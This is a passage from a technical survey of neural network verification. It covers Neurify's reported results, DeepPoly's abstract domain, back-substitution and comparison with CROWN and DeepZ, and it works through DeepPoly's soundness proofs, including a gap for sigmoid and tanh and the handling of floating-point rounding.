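*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reports that Neurify is 20 times faster than ReluVal on average. But the speed-ups it lists for all 15 properties have a mean of about 16 and a median of about 10, and the ratio of total running times is 9. For Reluplex, the paper gives 5,000 as the average speed-up in one place and as the maximum in another, while the median is about 1,100. The ReluVal and Reluplex times match those in the earlier ReluVal paper, so they probably come from those runs, and different hardware may explain part of the speed-up.

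Neurify's lead here is evidence that tighter equations pay off even on networks with few inputs, where bisection works well.

### Results on digit classifiers

According to the most quoted figure, the relaxation itself removes 59.64% more overestimation error on average than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. The paper does not name the networks or regions behind this number. Its detailed measurements instead compare the relaxation with plain interval arithmetic, on 100 images at five radii from 1 to 25. The average output width fell from 111.87 to 52.22 on a network with 48 ReLUs, from 230.27 to 101.72 on one with 100, and from 1,271.19 to 624.27 on one with two layers of 512. These are reductions of 51% to 56%, which the paper lists as improvements of 104% to 126% because it divides by the new width instead of the old one. Each width also includes the true output range, so the percentage reduction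 in overestimation error must be larger.

On the largest of these networks, Neurify proved 79 of 100 images robust at radius 5 and 33 at radius 10, given an hour per image. On a network of the same shape, ReluVal had dropped to 72% by radius 2.

To measure the effect of each technique separately, the Columbia group added symbolic linear relaxation to ReluVal but kept its input bisection. With ten minutes per image, this version settled about 15% more cases on average than the original. When hidden-neuron splits replaced bisection, the verifier settled up to 65% more cases than that, so on images the splitting strategy contributed more than the relaxation.

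A convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs gives a clearer picture of what refinement adds. Each row below covers 100 images.

| Radius | Undecided, relaxation alone | Undecided, with refinement | Proved robust | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
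| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Refinement settled 151 more of the 800 cases, an average of about 19 per radius. Up to radius 5, at least 59 of the 66 additional answers were proofs. From radius 10 upward, 84 of the 85 additional answers were counterexamples. Refinement therefore extended the range of provable radii only modestly, and at large radii it mainly found violations. The paper counts all undecided cases as timeouts, although, as another reviewer remarked, it is unclear what would keep running with refinement switched off.

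Neurify also compared well with the Carlini-Wagner attack at finding counterexamples. On 60 properties of the fully connected networks that Neurify had shown to be false, the attack found violations in 47% with 20 random starting points. The experiment included only these properties, so it doesn't measure how many violations the attack would find that Neurify would miss.

### Malware detection and self-driving

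For the malware classifiers, the property is that adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what the app does, cannot make it look benign. The paper's summary table lists 458 proofs and 21 counterexamples for Neurify on the smallest of the three networks, while the detailed table reverses these numbers. The summary is probably right, because the number of safe apps in the detailed table rises from 0 to 12 as the column values rise from 10 to 200. If those values limit how many permissions may change, the number of safe apps cannot rise, since a larger limit can only create violations. For the convolutional MNIST network, the summary table has the proofs and counterexamples reversed.

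The largest test used a network with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs, modelled on DAVE-2, NVIDIA's design for steering a car from camera images. The property requires the steering angle to change by less than 30 degrees. Neurify had an hour for each of ten images. When every pixel could change independently, it proved five images safe at radius 1, one at radius 2 and none at radius 5. It found violations for seven images at radius 5 and for all ten at radius 8.

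According to the poster, Neurify was the first system to scale to more than 10,000 ReLUs. Fast-Lin had already computed bounds for image classifiers of that size in tens of seconds, but it cannot search for counterexamples or refine its bounds.

Neurify did much better when brightness or contrast changed across the whole image. It proved all ten images safe for brightness shifts of up to 10, and three of them for shifts of up to 70. It also proved all ten safe for contrast changes of 1%, but only one when contrast could fall by half. A single number controls how a brightness or contrast change affects all 30,000 inputs, so Neurify bisects the range of that number, much as ReluVal bisects an input's range.

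## DeepPoly (2019): bounds in earlier layers, resolved back to the input

DeepPoly, developed at ETH Zurich, keeps linear bounds through unstable ReLUs, as Neurify does. But while Neurify always writes its equations in terms of the network's inputs, DeepPoly bounds each neuron in terms of the neurons just before it and substitutes back to the inputs only to compute numeric bounds. This delay lets terms cancel that Neurify would already have bounded separately.

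DeepPoly's design comes from abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that replaces the exact set of values a program can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe. An abstract domain is the family of constraint sets that an analysis uses for these descriptions, and an abstract transformer computes the constraints on an operation's output from those on its input. DeepPoly has its own domain and one transformer for each type of operation in a network.

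### The constraints on each neuron

Singh and colleagues treat a neuron's pre-activation and its ReLU output as two separate variables. They number all the variables in the order the network computes them, as in the small network. For each variable x_i, DeepPoly stores a lower expression L_i, an upper expression U_i, and concrete bounds l_i and u_i. Both expressions are linear and may refer only to variables numbered below i.

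These constraints describe the set of points where L_i ≤ x_i ≤ U_i for every i. The concrete bounds save work by letting DeepPoly look up the range of a ReLU's input rather than derive it again. They do not shrink the set, because DeepPoly computes them so that every point in the set already satisfies them.

General polyhedra, an abstract domain that Cousot and Halbwachs introduced in 1978, allow any number of linear constraints on any combination of variables. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes DeepPoly's domain as a specialised form of polyhedra that limits the number of constraints. DeepPoly stores 2n expressions for n variables, whereas general polyhedra can need exponentially many constraints, which Singh and colleagues consider infeasible for networks with thousands of neurons.

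Simpler domains than DeepPoly's include zones, which bound the difference between two variables; octagons, which bound sums as well as differences; and zonotopes, which result from bounding each ReLU by two parallel lines, as Neurify and Fast-Lin do. According to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), DeepPoly is more precise than all three on neural networks and faster than general polyhedra.

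### Transformers for sums and activation functions

A weighted sum is already a linear expression in earlier variables, so DeepPoly uses it as both L_i and U_i, which adds no error. Finding the concrete bounds is harder and requires back-substitution.

For a stable ReLU with input x_j, both expressions are exact. They are 0 if the ReLU is inactive and x_j if it is active. For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is the top edge of Ehlers's triangle, u_j·(x_j − l_j)/(u_j − l_j). The lower expression is λ·x_j, where λ is 0 or 1, whichever makes the area between the two lines smaller.

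In the unstable case, the concrete bounds on the output are λ·l_j and u_j. With λ = 1, the lower bound is negative, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A lower bound of 0 would be correct for the network, but the stored expressions still allow negative values. DeepPoly requires the concrete bounds to contain every value the expressions allow, so it keeps the negative bound.

Ehlers's triangle has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and DeepPoly keeps only one line in their place. Keeping both would multiply the constraints. In the small network, x5 would have the lower bounds 0 and x3, and x6 would have 0 and x4. Their sum, x7, would then have the four lower bounds 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. In general, a sum with p positive weights on unstable neurons would have 2^p lower bounds (more than a million for p = 20), and these would multiply again in the next layer. Planet avoids listing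 the combinations, but it has to run a linear-programming solver for every bound.

DeepPoly also covers sigmoid and tanh, S-shaped activation functions that curve upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. If l_j > 0, the straight line joining the curve's ends at l_j and u_j lies below the curve and becomes the lower bound. If u_j ≤ 0, that line lies above the curve and becomes the upper bound. Every other lower bound is a line through the left end, and every other upper bound is a line through the right end, with the smaller of the curve's slopes at l_j and u_j. Max pooling returns the largest of several values. If one value's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, DeepPoly copies that value exactly. Otherwise the lower expression is the value with the largest concrete lower bound, and the upper expression is the largest concrete upper bound, a constant.

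### Back-substitution

To find the concrete bounds of a weighted sum, DeepPoly starts with the sum itself, v + Σ w_j·x_j, and replaces each variable with one of its stored expressions. For the lower bound, a variable with a positive coefficient takes its lower expression and one with a negative coefficient takes its upper expression:

v + Σ_j ( max(w_j, 0)·L_j + min(w_j, 0)·U_j )

For the upper bound, the choices are reversed:

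v + Σ_j ( max(w_j, 0)·U_j + min(w_j, 0)·L_j )

The result is a linear expression in earlier variables. DeepPoly combines the terms for each variable and repeats the step. The stored expressions for the inputs are constants, so the last replacement leaves a number, which is l_i or u_i.

ReluVal uses formulas of the same form, but its L_j and U_j are expressions in the inputs, and it applies the rule once per neuron in a forward pass. DeepPoly chooses between L_j and U_j by the sign of the neuron's combined coefficient after all the later layers have contributed. If a neuron reaches the output by two routes whose effects cancel, its coefficient is zero, and the error in its relaxation does not affect the bound.

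Back-substitution finds the exact optimum under the constraints that DeepPoly stores. Once the earlier variables have values, x_j can take any value between L_j and U_j, whatever the other variables in its layer do, so choosing the worse end for each variable separately gives the optimum. *ConstraintFlow* (2024), which presents a language for specifying analyses of this kind, instead describes back-substitution as an approximate solution to a linear program over the constraints on all earlier neurons. A linear program built from Ehlers's full triangles can give a tighter bound than DeepPoly's constraints, because it includes the second lower edge of every unstable ReLU.

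Back-substitution resembles backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, since both multiply by the weight matrices from back to front. However, as *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) explains, backpropagation carries the gradient of a single number and usually starts only from the last layer. Back-substitution carries constraints and has to start from every layer, because each layer's relaxations need concrete bounds. This makes it the most computationally intensive part of the analysis.

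To save time, DeepPoly can stop back-substitution at an intermediate layer and use that layer's concrete bounds, or substitute all the way back to the inputs for only some neurons. Stopping at the previous layer gives interval arithmetic on that layer's bounds.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes another way to stop back-substitution early. The verifier also stores linear bounds on every neuron in terms of the inputs, and substitutes these at an intermediate layer. If it goes back only one layer before substituting them, the method is essentially Neurify's forward propagation, so forward propagation and full back-substitution are the two ends of a range.

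The last step does not require the input region to be a box. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which uses the same procedure for networks that encode data for transmission, gives the formula for a ball of radius ε around x⁰ in any ℓ_p norm. The extreme values of a·x + b over the ball are

a·x⁰ + b ± ε·‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the L∞ ball, q is 1 and this is the formula that ReluVal uses for a box.

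Floating-point rounding makes every coefficient slightly uncertain, so DeepPoly stores each one as a narrow interval and rounds its ends outward. If the interval contains zero, the sign rule doesn't determine whether to substitute L_j or U_j, so DeepPoly uses the concrete bounds of x_j for that term.

### The small network

In the shared two-input network, x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2]. The two possible lower lines leave equal areas, and in that case DeepPoly takes λ = 0. This gives 0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and 0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1. The rest of the analysis follows from these bounds:

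- For x7 = x5 + x6, the lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0. The upper expression is 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2, which becomes x1 + 2 because x2 cancels. Its largest value is 3, so x7 lies in [0, 3]. Inserting the concrete bounds of x5 and x6 would have given [0, 4].
- For x8 = x5 − x6, the lower expression is −0.5·x4 − 1 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1, and the upper expression is 0.5·x3 + 1 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. So x8 lies in [−2, 2].
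- The ReLU on x7 is stable, so x9 = x7 exactly. The ReLU on x8 is unstable, with 0 ≤ x10 ≤ 0.5·x8 + 1.
- For x11 = x9 + x10 + 1, the lower expression becomes x5 + x6 + 1 and then 1. The upper expression is x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2, which equals 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2. Another two replacements give x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, so x11 lies in [1, 5.5].
- For x12 = x10, the lower bound is 0. The upper expression 0.5·x8 + 1 becomes 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 1.5, so x12 lies in [0, 2].

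Subtracting these two intervals gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 for x11 − x12, which does not prove the property. DeepPoly instead adds a variable, x13 = x11 − x12, and treats it as one more weighted sum. The first replacement gives (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1. This becomes x5 + x6 + 1, which is at least 1 and at most x1 + 3. So x13 lies in [1, 4], and the property holds. With more classes, DeepPoly adds one such variable for each competing class.

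| Quantity | Plain intervals | Neurify | DeepPoly | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 4] | [−0.5, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [0.5, 6] | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12, outputs bounded separately | [−1, 7] | [−1.5, 6] | [−1, 5.5] | [1, 3] |
| x11 − x12, as one expression | [1, 5] | [0.5, 4] | [1, 4] | [1, 3] |

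On this network, DeepPoly's lower bounds are the same as those of plain intervals, and its upper bounds are at least as tight as Neurify's. Every method in the table proves the property once the subtraction is folded into the last layer.

Back-substitution cancels terms at every layer, whereas folding works only for the final subtraction. Suppose x7 and x8 each had an added bias of 2, which would keep both second-layer ReLUs active, and a third-layer neuron added their outputs to get (x5 + x6 + 2) + (x5 − x6 + 2) = 2·x5 + 4. Back-substitution cancels x6 and finds a lower bound of 4, which is exact. A method that had already written both neurons in terms of the inputs, with the same relaxations, would get a lower bound of 2, because it would have used the lower bound of x6 in one equation and its upper bound in the other.

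### CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), several of whom had helped create Fast-Lin, independently reached a closely related backward bound. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* presented their method, CROWN, about two months before the DeepPoly paper appeared. Like DeepPoly, CROWN gives each neuron one lower and one upper line, works backward from the output, and chooses between the lines by the sign of the combined coefficient.

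*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives both methods from one framework. According to the paper, DeepZ, an earlier verifier from ETH Zurich, uses parallel lines, as Fast-Lin and Neurify do, while CROWN and DeepPoly gain precision by letting the slopes differ.

For ReLUs, CROWN sets the lower slope by the same area rule as DeepPoly, except that when the areas are equal, CROWN uses 1 and DeepPoly uses 0. The areas are equal at both x3 and x4 in the small network. With slope 1, the lower bound on x7 falls from 0 to −2, and the lower bound on x11 − x12 falls from 1 to −1, so the proof would fail. Equal areas don't indicate which line is better for a particular property.

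The two methods differ more in scope. CROWN accepts any ℓ_p ball with p ≥ 1, bounds sigmoid and tanh with tangent lines that it finds by binary search, and can use quadratic bounds instead of linear ones. DeepPoly accounts for floating-point rounding and supports max pooling and convolutional networks.

Zhang and colleagues measured the largest radius CROWN could certify, averaged over 100 images. For L∞ changes, the average radius was 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. It was 26% larger on a seven-layer network of the same width for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. CROWN took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin on both networks.

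Later work uses terms from both groups. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) calls CROWN's procedure back-substitution, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains the same backward pass as part of a current verifier.

### Results on fully connected networks

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out any that the network misclassified. The networks had between 610 and 88,500 hidden units. The radius ε is measured on pixel values between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.01 is about 2.6 grey levels out of 255.

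Singh and colleagues (2019) compared DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) had introduced DeepZ as a faster and more precise successor to AI2, with abstract transformers designed for neural networks. DeepZ represents the constraints differently from Fast-Lin, but the two are equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks.

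All four verifiers ran on the smallest MNIST network, each using a single thread. DeepPoly proved the most images robust and was the fastest. DeepZ proved as many as Fast-Lin in as little as 40% of the time, while AI2 was slower and much less precise than the others. The remaining experiments compared only DeepPoly and DeepZ, using multi-core versions of both.

| Fully connected network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ, proved | DeepPoly, proved |
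|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine layers | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, four layers | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, six layers | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

On the ReLU networks in the table, DeepPoly proved between 20 and 23 percentage points more images robust than DeepZ. The gaps for sigmoid and tanh are much wider, but they depend on the radius. On the sigmoid network, DeepZ's success rate dropped sharply from ε = 0.02 onward, so a comparison at a smaller radius would have shown a smaller gap.

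DeepPoly achieved its extra precision without taking longer than DeepZ. It was up to 4 times faster on the MNIST ReLU networks in the table and up to 7 times faster on the CIFAR-10 ones. On the sigmoid and tanh networks, it averaged at most 15 seconds per image, compared with up to 35 for DeepZ.

On two of the MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues also counted the hidden units each verifier had to treat as unstable. DeepPoly's count was lower at every radius. Its advantage therefore grows with depth, because tighter bounds in one layer leave fewer ReLUs to relax in the next.

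### Results on convolutional networks

DeepPoly's advantage was smaller on the convolutional networks, which were larger. The table covers networks trained with DiffAI, a method that uses a verifier's bounds during training to make the finished network easier to verify. Times are averages in seconds.

| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ, proved | DeepPoly, proved | DeepZ (s) | DeepPoly (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
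| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

DeepPoly was between 3 and 10 times slower than DeepZ on these networks, and it was also slower on every smaller convolutional network. Singh and colleagues attribute this to DeepZ's representation making better use of sparsity, since a neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer.

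DeepZ was slightly more precise than DeepPoly in some of these benchmarks, although the paper states that DeepPoly is always more precise than its competitors. On ConvBig at ε = 0.2, DeepZ verified 79% of images and DeepPoly 78%. DeepZ was also slightly ahead on a smaller DiffAI-trained MNIST network at radii up to 0.1, and on a CIFAR-10 network of similar design at 0.008. DeepPoly verified more images at larger radii, for example 70% to DeepZ's 53% on the small MNIST network at ε = 0.12.

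Such exceptions are possible because neither DeepPoly's nor DeepZ's relaxation of an unstable ReLU contains the other. With λ = 0, DeepPoly rules out the negative outputs that DeepZ allows near l, but near u it allows outputs close to zero that DeepZ rules out. With λ = 1, DeepZ is tighter near l and DeepPoly is tighter near u. DeepPoly's relaxation never has the larger area, but a particular property may depend on the region where DeepZ is tighter. All the exceptions involve networks trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotope bounds like DeepZ's, so the training may also favour DeepZ.

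Many of DeepPoly's failures at large radii probably come from loose bounds rather than from networks that are not robust. PRIMA, a later method that bounds several neurons jointly, proved 775 of 929 correctly classified images (83%) robust at ε = 0.3 on an MNIST ConvBig network trained with DiffAI. DeepPoly proved 43% of a smaller set of images robust, apparently on the same network. The PRIMA figures come from ETH Zurich's documentation for ERAN, the analyser that now includes DeepPoly.

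Singh and colleagues also proved that the 610-unit MNIST network recognises one image of a 3 after any pixel changes of up to 0.001 followed by any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. They split the rotation into 220 half-degree ranges, computed a box containing all the images each range could produce, and ran DeepPoly on every box, which took about eight minutes in total.

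## The proof that DeepPoly's bounds are sound

The robustness results in the previous section count as proofs only if DeepPoly's bounds contain every value the network can produce. Singh and colleagues prove this for each type of operation, and chaining the operations extends the result to a whole network. The proofs assume exact real arithmetic, so DeepPoly needs modified constraints to keep its bounds sound when a computer rounds.

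### Two requirements on every transformer

Let a stand for everything DeepPoly has stored about the variables x_1 to x_{i−1}, and let γ(a) be the set of points that satisfy L_k ≤ x_k ≤ U_k for each of them. The next operation f computes x_i. Its transformer extends a to a′ by adding L_i, U_i, l_i and u_i, and it has to meet two requirements:

- Soundness: take any point in γ(a) and append the value that f really computes from it. The longer point must lie in γ(a′).
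- The domain invariant: every point in γ(a′) must also satisfy l_k ≤ x_k ≤ u_k for every k up to i.

The invariant ensures that the concrete bounds l_i and u_i are correct. Soundness alone does not, because these bounds do not appear in the definition of γ. For a weighted sum, L_i and U_i both equal the sum, so the transformer would count as sound even if it always stored the interval [5, 6]. The error would then affect the next ReLU, where l_i and u_i determine whether the ReLU is stable and where its upper line goes.

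The invariant is also why an unstable ReLU with λ = 1 keeps a negative lower bound. Suppose x_j ranges over [−1, 3] and x_i = ReLU(x_j). DeepPoly stores x_j ≤ x_i ≤ 0.75·(x_j + 1). These constraints allow any x_i from −1 to 0 when x_j = −1, so l_i has to be −1.

If l_i were 0 and a second ReLU, with output x_k, took x_i as its input, the second ReLU's transformer would treat it as active and record x_k = x_i. The constraints allow the point x_j = x_i = −1, where the second ReLU outputs 0 but the recorded equation gives x_k = −1. The second transformer would therefore be unsound by the definition above, even though no input to the network produces that point.

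This restriction comes from DeepPoly's definition of γ rather than from the network. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepPoly with a different definition, which includes l_k ≤ x_k ≤ u_k in the set itself. The invariant then holds automatically, and the proof for each transformer must instead show that the real output lies between l_i and u_i. Under that definition, 0 is a valid lower bound for the ReLU with λ = 1. This fits a general principle in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) that the intersection of two sound results is itself sound. Here the intersection would combine DeepPoly's two lines with the bound from interval arithmetic.

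### The ReLU transformer

For an unstable ReLU, soundness rests on one inequality. If l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1, then

λ·x ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

The proof has two cases:

- If x < 0, the middle term is 0. The left side is at most 0 because λ is not negative. The right side is at least 0 because u and u − l are positive and x ≥ l.
- If x ≥ 0, the middle term is x. The left side is at most x because λ ≤ 1. For the right side, multiply x ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l) by u − l and cancel u·x from both sides. This leaves −l·x ≤ −l·u, which holds because −l is positive and x ≤ u.

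The inequality holds for every slope λ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly uses only 0 and 1, but the proof also works for methods with a different rule for setting λ within that range.

The ReLU transformer is sound in each of three cases, provided the invariant holds for the earlier variables. If u_j ≤ 0, then x_j ≤ 0 at every point of γ(a) by the invariant, so the ReLU outputs 0, as DeepPoly stores. If l_j ≥ 0, the same reasoning gives x_i = x_j. If the ReLU is unstable, l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j by the invariant, so the ReLU's output lies between the two lines.

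The new variable must also satisfy the invariant. For an unstable ReLU, both lines are nondecreasing in x_j, so on [l_j, u_j] the lower line is at least λ·l_j and the upper line is at most u_j, which are the bounds DeepPoly stores. For max pooling, the argument is that the largest of several values is at least as large as any one of them and no larger than the largest of their upper bounds.

### Why back-substitution gives valid bounds

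For a weighted sum, the stored expressions are trivially sound because they are the sum itself. The main step is to prove that back-substitution produces concrete bounds that satisfy the invariant.

Let b_1 be the lower expression L_i, and let b_2, b_3 and so on be the expressions that follow from it, one replacement at a time. The claim is that each of them is at most x_i at every point of γ(a′). For b_1 this is one of the stored constraints. Now suppose it holds for b_s = v + Σ w_j·x_j. Every point of γ(a′) satisfies L_j ≤ x_j ≤ U_j. If w_j is positive, then w_j·x_j ≥ w_j·L_j. If w_j is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so w_j·x_j ≥ w_j·U_j. Adding the terms gives

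x_i ≥ b_s ≥ v + Σ_j ( max(w_j, 0)·L_j + min(w_j, 0)·U_j ) = b_{s+1}.

So b_{s+1} is also at most x_i, and by induction the claim holds for every expression in the sequence. The proof for the upper bound is the same with the inequalities reversed.

The process ends because L_j and U_j refer only to variables numbered below j. Each replacement lowers the highest variable number in the expression by at least one, so a constant remains after at most i − 1 replacements. That constant is at most x_i at every point of γ(a′), so it is a valid l_i. In a layered network, each replacement removes a whole layer of variables. For x11 in the small network, the limit is ten replacements, but the lower bound takes three and the upper bound takes five.

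The induction also shows that stopping back-substitution early is sound. Every expression in the sequence is a valid bound, and the concrete bounds that DeepPoly then substitutes into the last expression hold by the invariant.

The induction works for any order of replacement, but as Singh, Sarita and colleagues note, the order affects precision. This matters in networks with skip connections, which carry a value past one or more layers, but not in layered networks, where all the variables in an expression belong to the same layer. Let q lie in [0, 2] and r in [0, 1], let p = q + r, and look for a lower bound on p − q. Replacing p first gives q + r − q = r, which is at least 0. Replacing p and q together gives q + r − 2, which can be as low as −2, a valid but looser bound. The formula in the DeepPoly paper replaces all variables together, while the specification by Singh, Sarita and colleagues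 starts with the latest layer.

### From single operations to the whole network

At the input, L_k and U_k are the constants l_k and u_k, so γ(a) is exactly the input box and the invariant holds. When the network runs on any input in the box, the list of values computed so far stays inside γ after each operation because the transformer is sound. The transformer also preserves the invariant for the next operation. At the end, the complete list of values lies in γ, so every value lies between its concrete bounds.

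The same argument has a compact form. For two successive operations f and g with transformers f♯ and g♯,

g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f♯(a))) ⊆ γ(g♯(f♯(a))),

where f and g act on sets of points by appending the computed value to each one. The first inclusion uses the soundness of f♯ and the fact that enlarging a set cannot remove anything from its image under g. The second is the soundness of g♯. Repeating the step covers any number of layers.

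In a robustness proof, the last variables are differences between outputs, so DeepPoly's lower bounds on them also hold for the actual differences.

### Exact transformers and loose bounds

Singh and colleagues prove that the transformer for weighted sums is exact as well as sound. Appending the real sum to each point in γ(a) produces all of γ(a′), not just a subset of it, so the transformer adds no impossible points of its own. Singh, Laurel and colleagues call this property of a domain "completeness", which is unrelated to whether a verifier is complete.

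Interval arithmetic is not exact in this sense, even when each interval is as tight as possible. In the small network, it places x3 and x4 in [−2, 2], but this box contains the point x3 = x4 = 2, which no allowed input can produce because it would require x1 = 2. DeepPoly excludes that point because it keeps the equations x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2.

However, exactness relates γ(a′) to γ(a), not to the values the network can produce. If γ(a) already contains impossible points, an exact transformer passes them on. This is why x7 = x5 + x6 has an upper bound of 3 when its true maximum is 2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both x3 and x4 equal 1. In the network, x5 and x6 are then also 1, but the relaxed constraints allow each to be 1.5, which gives a sum of 3.

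Full back-substitution adds no error, so the whole error of 1 comes from the two ReLUs. Stopping at an earlier layer loosens only the concrete bounds, because the expressions L_7 and U_7 are still exact.

### A gap in the proof for sigmoid and tanh

Soundness depends on every transformer preserving the invariant, and the printed proof does not quite show that the sigmoid and tanh transformers do. Let g be either function, and let x_i = g(x_j). DeepPoly stores one line below the curve, one line above it, and the concrete bounds g(l_j) and g(u_j).

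The soundness proof for these functions is correct. When l_j > 0, the lower line joins the two ends of the curve, and the curve stays above it because it bends downward on that interval. Otherwise, the lower line starts at the left end of the curve, with a slope no greater than the curve's slope anywhere on the interval. The curve therefore rises at least as fast as the line and never drops below it. The same reasoning, applied from the right end, shows that the curve never rises above the upper line.

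The problem is in the proof of the invariant (Theorem 4.7). It derives g(l_j) ≤ x_i ≤ g(u_j) from three facts: x_j lies in [l_j, u_j], g is increasing, and x_i = g(x_j). But DeepPoly stores only the two lines, not the equality, and the soundness proof explicitly drops the equality. For tanh on [−1, 1], the lines allow x_i to be anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.34 at x_j = 0, although tanh(0) = 0. The printed argument shows that the interval contains the network's values, but the invariant has to hold at every point of γ(a′).

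The difference matters for a ReLU with λ = 1. Since the ReLU never decreases as its input grows, the same argument would give l_i = max(0, l_j) = 0, which the invariant rules out.

For sigmoid and tanh the theorem is nevertheless true, and the repair is short. The lower line passes through the point (l_j, g(l_j)), the upper line passes through (u_j, g(u_j)), and both have positive slopes. For any x_j in [l_j, u_j],

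g(l_j) ≤ L_i ≤ x_i ≤ U_i ≤ g(u_j).

If l_j = u_j, both expressions are the constant g(l_j), so the invariant holds. The repair uses only the stored constraints and requires no change to DeepPoly.

### Rounding

Floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits, which can break any of these inequalities. Take an unstable ReLU with l = −1 and u = 0.5. Its upper line is x/3 + 1/3, which equals the ReLU's output of 0.5 at x = 0.5. A computer that kept three significant digits would store the line as 0.333·x + 0.333, which gives 0.4995 at x = 0.5 and so falls below the ReLU's output. Real computers make much smaller rounding errors, but the inequality can still fail.

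DeepPoly's interval coefficients prevent this. A point satisfies the constraints if x_i is at least the smallest value of L_i and at most the largest value of U_i. In the three-digit example, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334], so the upper line reaches 0.167 + 0.334 = 0.501 at x = 0.5, which is above the ReLU's value of 0.5. The lower line doesn't need interval coefficients, because its slope is either 0 or 1, and both are exact in floating-point arithmetic.

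Back-substitution then needs a rule for each possible position of a coefficient interval [w⁻, w⁺]. For a lower bound, DeepPoly uses these:

- If w⁻ ≥ 0, it multiplies the interval by L_j.
- If w⁺ ≤ 0, it multiplies the interval by U_j.
- If w⁻ < 0 < w⁺, it replaces the whole term with a constant: the smallest value of w·x_j for any w in [w⁻, w⁺] and any x_j in [l_j, u_j], rounded outward.

For an upper bound, L_j and U_j swap places and the constant is the largest value of the product. When back-substitution ends, the remaining constant is also an interval. DeepPoly uses its lower end as l_i when computing a lower bound and its upper end as u_i when computing an upper bound.

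Suppose x_j reaches the output by two routes, which contribute 1/3 and −1/3 to its coefficient. In exact arithmetic they cancel. With three digits, the coefficient is [0.333, 0.334] + [−0.334, −0.333] = [−0.001, 0.001]. If x_j lies in [0, 2], the smallest possible product is −0.002, so DeepPoly adds −0.002 to the lower bound, which makes it looser by 0.002. Using the lower expression L_j = 0 instead would give 0, which is too high if the coefficient is −0.001 and x_j is 2. The constant −0.002 is valid only because [l_j, u_j] contains every value of x_j that the constraints allow, so this rule also depends on the invariant.

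Sigmoid and tanh need another safeguard. When l_j and u_j are close together, the slope of the line joining the curve's ends is one tiny difference divided by another, and rounding can tilt the line enough that it crosses the curve. Singh and colleagues report that this happens often for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects these cases and instead uses constant bounds, with g(l_j) rounded down as the lower bound and g(u_j) rounded up as the upper bound.

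*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* explains in its appendix that Neurify also rounds outward, after every floating-point computation, and that its prototype uses 32-bit numbers.

The evidence that DeepPoly's floating-point version is sound is weaker than for the real-number version, because Singh and colleagues give the modified rules without repeating the proofs. The printed rules account for rounding in DeepPoly's own calculations, but they don't fully account for rounding in the network, because back-substitution can cancel terms that the running network has already rounded.

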